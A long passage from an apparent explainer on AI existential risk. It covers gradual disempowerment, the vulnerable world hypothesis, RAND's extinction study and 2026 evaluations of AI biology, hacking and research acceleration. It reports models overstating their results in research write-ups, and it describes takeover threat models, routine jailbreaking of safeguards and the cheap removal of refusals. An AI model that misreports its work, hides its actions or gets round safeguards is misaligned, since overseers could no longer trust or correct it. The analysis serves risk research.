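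His third prediction was about how all this wealth would be used. Until now, people have been almost the only force shaping the world that has goals. A company such as PepsiCo has goals of a sort, but it consists of people, and the law makes it serve other people. A fully automated company might keep pursuing profit in ways that no human cared about. Close supervision would be difficult. If machines did the work of seven trillion people, each of seven billion humans would have the equivalent of a thousand workers to oversee.

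Christiano thought the first two changes were likely and would probably do more good than harm. The third was more speculative, but he thought it mattered most for the long run, because it could permanently change what civilisation is for. He also thought it would be the easiest to prevent, since stopping growth or keeping everyone in work would mean giving up enormous benefits, while keeping machines in the service of human goals would mean giving up much less. People might still fail to prevent it. Christiano doubted that most people cared much whether the machines that came to hold resources shared their long-term values, and he expected the machines themselves to argue persuasively that they deserved equal moral standing.

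### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how this could happen. Kulveit and colleagues first ask why governments and companies serve people at all, however imperfectly. People have some direct control through voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.

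A government, even a dictatorship, needs taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. It has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, and they can refuse orders or join a revolt. A company needs workers and customers, and customers get most of their money by working. Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies could become.

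AI could remove these forms of dependence one by one. If machines did most of the work, most people would no longer live on wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would collect their taxes from AI businesses, so their revenue would depend less on citizens' health and schooling. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Machines would produce much of the news, art and companionship that people consume. Harmful ideas could keep spreading among AI systems even if they ruined the people who believed them.

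Jan Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue. Kulveit says in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on taxes from most of their citizens.

Using one institution to correct another can strain the one doing the correcting. Suppose automation destroys most wages, and the government replaces them with a basic income. People can buy food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, AI companies have grown rich and can spend heavily on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win rules that make them richer still. Fixing the economy has therefore put more strain on politics, just as politics was becoming less responsive to voters.

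### Why competitors might delegate too much

People could lose control of the future even if nobody wants that to happen. Imagine two firms that make the same product and earn 10 each. Each firm can keep people in charge of its important decisions or delegate those decisions to AI. If only one firm delegates, it takes customers worth 5 from the other. But each firm that delegates also makes the economy harder for people to steer, which costs each firm's owners 2.

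| | Firm B keeps people in charge | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps people in charge** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 13 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A gets 13, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 more by delegating, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and get 6, although each would get 10 if neither delegated. Two armies could face a similar choice. An army that waits for officers to approve each strike might lose to one that lets machines decide, and the pressure to delegate would be stronger because the losing country could lose its independence.

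A fine of more than 3 for delegating would lead both firms to keep people in charge. They would also do so if the customers at stake were worth less than 2, since delegating would then cost a firm more than it gained. The example assumes that delegation does harm. Without the cost of 2, both firms would still delegate, but neither would be worse off.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers whether humanity can avoid an "evolutionary" future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

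Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. States could also cooperate without one, as they did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before ships reached them. In the example of the two firms, a world government could impose the fine, the firms could cooperate by agreeing to keep people in charge, or a strong defence would reduce what each could lose to the other.

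If competition decides the future whenever all three conditions are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent. Assadi gives no estimate, but suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that cooperation will then fail, and a 50% chance that defence will then have no lasting advantage. That person should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more, provided humanity is not destroyed first. To dismiss the possibility, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

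Much of modern life does not seem ruthlessly competitive. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive. He suspects that wealth and rapid change make such choices possible, since rapid change keeps altering what counts as an advantage. If growth and invention eventually slow, competition could have more time to eliminate practices that people value but that put them at a disadvantage.

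AI could make an evolutionary future more or less likely. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve quickly under competition and lose any goal that did not help them work. But machines do not die and could carry out one generation's wishes for a very long time. They might also help rivals negotiate or enforce treaties, though both sides would have to trust the machines. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote dishonest software for a fictional nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program looked harmless but could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

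### From lost influence to extinction

People could lose nearly all their influence and still live well. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 5%. They would be five times as rich as before, but most economic decisions would no longer depend on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues use "absolute disempowerment" to mean that people can no longer meet their basic needs. The economy can produce more computers but not more land. If people together received 5% of all income, and spent the same fraction of it on land as AI-run businesses did, they would end up with about 5% of the land, far less than they farm today. Food could become unaffordable even as entertainment became almost free. Industries that make things only humans need might also close for lack of paying customers. Kulveit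 and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or war.

Losing influence could lead to human extinction, but would not by itself guarantee it. Christiano's point that even slight concern for people might save them after a takeover applies here too, because feeding everyone would take a shrinking share of a growing economy. For extinction to happen, people who grow food on their own land would also have to lose that land, through sale, taxation or force. Kulveit and colleagues describe how necessities could become too expensive, but do not show that this would happen to everyone everywhere.

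Losing influence could still be an existential catastrophe if the loss were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A country that let AI run its railways would not meet this condition if people could still change or replace the system. The danger is hard to place on a graph of the hazard rate because the catastrophe happens when recovery becomes impossible, and nobody may notice at the time, since daily life could go on improving for decades.

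AI could also slowly damage institutions until a shock they would otherwise have survived destroys them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk accumulative if many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, and decisive if the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

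Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has undermined democracy. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggle to restore order because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Most of these problems would be survivable separately. The hazard rate rises because the earlier damage makes each new shock more likely to be fatal, even if shocks do not become more common.

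Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a local failure can become a global one, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors would be unable to rebuild over the following centuries. The collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only if they could not. Her scenario also differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions may keep working very well, but not for people.

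### Property, votes and loyal machines

People can have power without working. Shareholders can replace a company's managers without visiting its offices, and retired people vote. If the law continued to protect property and elections, people might keep control of an economy in which machines did all the work.

Property is a weaker protection than it seems, partly because many people own very little. Property can also give its owners less power over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners of old assets can fall behind when growth is fast, but not that they would become destitute, and the people who overtook the aristocrats were also human. A greater danger for owners is that their property rights are only as secure as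 the government whose courts and police enforce them.

The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so free institutions can survive when a government gains a large income that does not come from its citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people to staff its offices, hospitals and army, and no country has yet shown that democracy can last when the government needs its citizens for almost nothing.

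People would probably also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. He expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before it arrives.

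Jedlička is right that neither account explains why opposition would fail everywhere. But resistance depends on leverage, and people may have less of it the longer they wait. A strike, for example, achieves little once machines can do the strikers' work. The conflict Jedlička expects could also be dangerous in itself, especially between countries that fear falling behind.

The most hopeful reply is that AI could represent people instead of displacing them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would faithfully advance a person's interests while keeping up with other machines. A delegate could read every contract and proposed law that affected its owner, and negotiate as fast as a company's own systems. If most people had good delegates before they lost their wealth and political power, much of the danger might disappear.

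But competitive pressure would remain even if the delegates were loyal. In the two-firm example, a perfectly loyal adviser would tell each owner to delegate, because that is the better choice whatever the other firm does. The advisers would have to arrange a binding agreement to get both owners the outcome they prefer.

An AI delegate could also change what its owner wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in real life, treats deferring to an AI as harmful only when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes a related danger he calls agenda control. The AI has no vote, but it chooses which options people see, so they never consider the ones it left out.

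### Evidence from 2026

If AI is making workers dispensable, labour's share of income should fall. The economist Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), treats such a fall as the surest sign that businesses are adopting AI agents. Suppose workers receive 60% of income and the owners of capital, such as machines and software, receive 40%. AI then halves the cost of capital relative to wages. If firms respond by using twice as much capital per worker, the shares stay the same. But if machines are such good substitutes for people that firms use four times as much capital per worker, capital's income doubles relative to wages, from 40:60 to 80:60, and labour's share falls to about 43%.

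Labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

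It is much less clear that AI is responsible. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the share was stable at around 63% in the late 20th century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, long before modern AI. It also finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles what happened after earlier recessions. Prakken adds that the official figure counts customs duties as part of output, although that money goes to neither workers nor owners. After removing such taxes, he found no decline between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026. His data do not cover the two most recent quarters.

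Evidence from hiring has a similar problem. Job advertisements have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but research reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* dates the start of the decline to 2022, before ChatGPT, and links it to rising interest rates. Growth has not taken off as Christiano predicted, either. The Tribune reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This does not refute him, because he was describing a world in which machines can do everything people can, but it means that the economic changes behind gradual disempowerment have barely begun to appear in national statistics.

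Delegation is easy to see, because companies are selling assistants with access to much of a person's life. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* reports that Meta's assistant Muse can use a person's email, calendar, bank accounts and stored files, and can answer messages and make reservations. This does not show that users have lost control, since someone who lets an assistant book a table can still cancel the booking. Boudreaux would track how often people override an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Delegation would still be hard to measure, as a steady fall in overrides could mean that the advice was improving or that people had stopped checking it. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warns in the CBS News article that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and may then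 be unable to step in when a system fails.

Competition among AI developers shows the pressure to keep going more directly. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both called for slower AI development, and that Amodei wants coordination across the industry. Their companies have still kept releasing new systems. Firms that preferred a joint slowdown but would not stop alone would behave this way, but so would firms that had no real wish to slow down.

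Basu sees the same problem between the United States and China, since either could surge ahead if the other held back. He wants the two governments to negotiate a global agreement, but he doesn't think the United States should race at full speed if they fail. He argues that the United States used atomic bombs in war only while it had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold after other countries acquired them. The analogy is imperfect because nuclear deterrence gives each side a reason not to use its weapons, whereas a country has to use AI to benefit from it.

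## How does machine intelligence change the danger from other technologies?

Even if people keep full control of AI, they could die of something it helped them make, such as an engineered disease. AI could give many people abilities that only a few experts have now, and it could speed up the invention of weapons that nobody yet knows how to make. Both would raise the hazard rate. AI could also lower the rate by strengthening defences, so much depends on whether those defences are ready in time.

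### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Balls can't be put back, because technologies can't be uninvented. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

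Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know how hard it would be to build a weapon. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to make a bomb from common materials. A government could close its physics departments and confiscate the materials, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the secret and some people would hide their supplies. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities.

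The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

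Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A black ball could therefore leave billions of people alive, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention would cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

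He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that almost anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that would prevent retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
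| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could contribute to all of these types of vulnerability. For example, nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that an enemy cannot find, and Bostrom's example of a type 2a vulnerability includes a technology for tracking them. If AI could locate submarines by combining data from many sensors, each side might fear losing its weapons and be tempted to fire first. The two firms in the previous section that both delegate too much to machines face a small-scale version of a type 2b vulnerability.

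The connection with type 1 is the most direct. Suppose one person in a million would cause mass destruction if able to. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.1%. The chance rises to 63% with a million people and nearly 100% with ten million. The calculation assumes that ability and motive are unrelated. At present, someone who wants to make a biological weapon usually needs years of training, which may put off many of the people most likely to use one. AI that supplied the expertise would remove that obstacle.

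### Would obedient machines be safe?

The physicist Michael Nielsen applied Bostrom's hypothesis to AI in a 2025 talk. He argued that the basic danger is the power machines give to whoever uses them, since a superhuman scientific adviser that obeyed everyone would help even a doomsday cult. In his view, people worry too much about whether machines will escape human control.

One such cult was the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which by the mid-1990s had recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to bring one about. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian whom Nielsen cites, but the group's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

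Nielsen doubts that the obvious solution, training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, would last. Armies will want systems without such limits, and so will some people who think knowledge should be free. Anyone who has a copy of a model can also train it to stop refusing. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make one freely available model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen adds that the same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, made much of modern medicine and electronics possible, but it also contributed to nuclear weapons.

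His most controversial conclusion is that alignment research may do harm, because making AI easier to control also makes it easier to sell, which brings powerful systems sooner without making the world less vulnerable to how people use them. One reader replied that developers could align an AI to a principle such as not inventing technologies that human institutions cannot handle. Scientists have often foreseen dangers well in advance, as Szilard did, so a more capable machine should be able to do the same. The reader also pointed out that AI systems could kill everyone without inventing anything, if they controlled enough robots and infrastructure.

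Careful alignment could therefore reduce the danger from inventions as well as the danger of takeover, but only if nobody builds an equally capable system without it. Alignment also matters to defenders, who cannot rely on an AI to protect a power grid unless they trust the AI. The danger also depends on how widely the best systems spread. If a few companies run these systems and monitor how people use them, a cult will find it hard to get help. But those companies, or the governments that supervise them, would have enormous power over everyone else.

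### Objections to the urn

People have some choice about what they invent, unlike someone drawing balls at random from Bostrom's urn. Nielsen describes several scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. When they realised that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, they gave up the work before making any and published a warning in *Science*. This kind of restraint works while only a few laboratories have the necessary skill, and AI could make it less effective by giving more laboratories that skill.

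How dangerous a technology is also depends on what people have already invented. A new virus is much less dangerous in a world that can produce a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable. But this dependence means that technologies are not simply black or white balls, and that the order in which they arrive matters.

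The hypothesis is also almost impossible to refute. However many harmless inventions people make, the next one might be the exception. If better policing or an international agreement prevents a disaster, a defender can say that the world has partly left the default condition. The urn metaphor is therefore a good reason to examine particular technologies for danger, but it does not provide an estimate of the hazard rate.

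Critics have objected most strongly to the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to cope with type 1 vulnerabilities would require real-time worldwide surveillance, possibly before the dangerous technology exists. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the EA Forum, replies that state surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. It would be unnecessary if cheap defences made an attack harmless, and it might be insufficient because nobody would be watching the state, which could use the weapon itself or make its own rule permanent. Bostrom leaves open whether such surveillance would be desirable, since other considerations could outweigh the ones he discusses.

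### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers can study known dangers without guessing which technologies are yet to be invented. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. It examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

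| Means | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and spread out, even for all of the more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Near-total lethality seems possible, but isolated communities would have to be reached or killed in some other way |
| Ordinary global warming | Probably not | People could move, if necessary towards the poles |
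| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, if produced in sufficient quantity | They could make the whole planet uninhabitable |

The difficulty in every case is killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The team thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

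The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that a conqueror does not need to kill everyone to take control. German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control could then take as long as it needed to do anything else, including killing the survivors. The group also objects that RAND considered only three methods, while a superintelligence might think of others.

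The comparison with Rotterdam is consistent with RAND's estimates of who would survive each disaster, but it shows that those estimates matter less if a takeover comes first. They matter much more when the attackers are human, because a cult that released a disease with an AI's help would have no way to find and kill the people who had escaped it. Human misuse of AI should therefore be much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Such misuse would still add to existential risk if the survivors could never rebuild.

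RAND also considered each danger separately, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that AI is changing how nuclear, biological and cyber risks interact. For example, hackers who interfered with a missile warning system could convince a government that it was under attack. A resulting nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it could destroy the laboratories and hospitals they would need in a later pandemic.

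### Evidence from biology

Nobody can responsibly run a full experiment to measure how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon, so researchers test knowledge and harmless laboratory skills instead. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists answered 22% correctly, even with internet access and questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

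The British government reported similar findings in December 2025, based on two years of testing by AISI. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the best systems did better than researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

The results of a randomised trial are less alarming. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of harmless tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on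 most of the individual tasks.

Knowing the answer to a question is evidently different from making an experiment work. Much laboratory skill is physical, and beginners may not notice the mistakes they need explained. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, or about the much stronger models available by December 2026.

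Safeguards have improved too. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general method of getting around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. But they eventually succeeded with every system they tested.

### Evidence from hacking

The evidence is much stronger for hacking, because testers can build a realistic computer network and let a model attack it without harming anyone. In 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks that AISI gave them. By 2025 they completed about half, and one model had completed a task that normally requires up to ten years of experience. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

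AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, a simulated network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had stronger security controls than the earlier one, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

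| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This was small-scale original research in a field where discoveries can do harm.

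The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems watching for intruders. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

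A second set of tests suggests there are still limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

The versions customers get have safeguards, unlike those AISI tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts across conversations, which should make repeated attempts riskier for attackers.

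That protection disappears once people can download a similar model. Haigh cites an AISI estimate that downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones, and he expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

Hacking matters to existential risk mainly because it could give an attacker control of something else, such as a chemical plant, a weapons system or a copy of a powerful AI model. Hacking alone could not kill everybody. Control of physical systems was one of the four capabilities that RAND thought an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. There is now much stronger evidence that AI can hack into computers than that it can do the other things on RAND's list.

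### How research could speed itself up

Besides helping with dangers that people already know about, AI could bring new ones sooner. AI research is mental work, so better AI systems can help produce still better ones, as Good foresaw. If this feedback were strong enough, it would cause what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers double their working speed in 12 months, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Because the improved researchers work twice as fast, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. If nothing else slowed them, every later doubling would happen within four years of the start. But if each doubling took three times as much work as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, and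 progress would slow.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They observe that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort should grow at closer to AI's rate. They think this could happen even without a strong feedback loop, because companies keep building more computers and using them more efficiently.

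To show what this would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come less than four months after the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in about 31 hours. Governments would have had a tenth of the time to understand each new weapon and agree on rules for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people can leave every problem to a future superintelligence, because some of the new dangers would arrive before it did.

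The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest part of research can also limit progress. If AI did 90% of research instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI became. Thorstad adds that chips are approaching physical limits, and that large increases in computing power often bring much smaller improvements in performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength.

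These are strong objections to the claim that an explosion would continue until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. They are weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which requires only a tenfold speed-up lasting a decade. A process with the bottleneck described above could still produce that speed-up.

The bottleneck would also slow some fields more than others. A computer can check a proof or run a program almost immediately, but biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and engineers for factories to be built. AI should therefore speed up hacking before it speeds up the invention of new diseases. This fits the evidence from 2026, in which the clearest advances are in software and mathematics.

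### How much faster is AI research already?

In November 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, published the best evidence so far on the feedback loop. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

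The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Its tests use tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on everything else. Progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. On the other hand, the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times.

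Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on X that publishing it might show competitors how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reason may be good, but removing the evidence leaves governments and the public dependent on METR's judgement about a development that could affect everyone.

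Epoch AI, another research group, had tested the feedback loop more directly a month earlier. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed but the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

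These findings are compatible because METR studied a company in which people choose the direction of research and AI helps them pursue it, whereas Epoch AI left the models to find a new direction themselves. AI can evidently make human researchers much more productive before it can replace them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, most of the time saved by individuals did not turn into faster progress for the company. This is what we would expect if Thorstad is right about bottlenecks.

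AI's acceleration of AI research should level off if human judgement remains a bottleneck, but the feedback could become much stronger if newer models can also choose good research directions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The record so far is too short to show that it does. People at Anthropic told METR that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that fully autonomous work may soon play a larger part.

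A company may also be slow to recognise such a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Faster research makes such a delay more dangerous, because more will have changed by the time anyone notices.

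### Can defence arrive before attack?

The same abilities that help attackers can help defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or the programmer fix it. AI could also help people design vaccines, recognise new diseases and check that countries are keeping their promises. These defences would protect people only if they were in use before the attack, and each has its own delays.

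Inventing a vaccine is often a smaller problem than testing and producing it. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators did not authorise it until December, because the company first had to test it on thousands of people and build up production. AI could save little time on the design, which took only two days. It might help more by predicting which vaccines will fail, but defenders would still need factories and trial sites that were ready before an outbreak. Masks and air filters have the advantage of working against many diseases, including unknown ones, and people can stockpile them.

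Early detection gives every other measure more time. If the number of infections doubles every three days, discovering an outbreak two weeks earlier means facing about 25 times fewer cases. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, and AI could help pick out a dangerous sequence among millions of harmless ones. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what their customers request. But a customer refused by one company can go to a less careful one, so screening rules need to apply everywhere.

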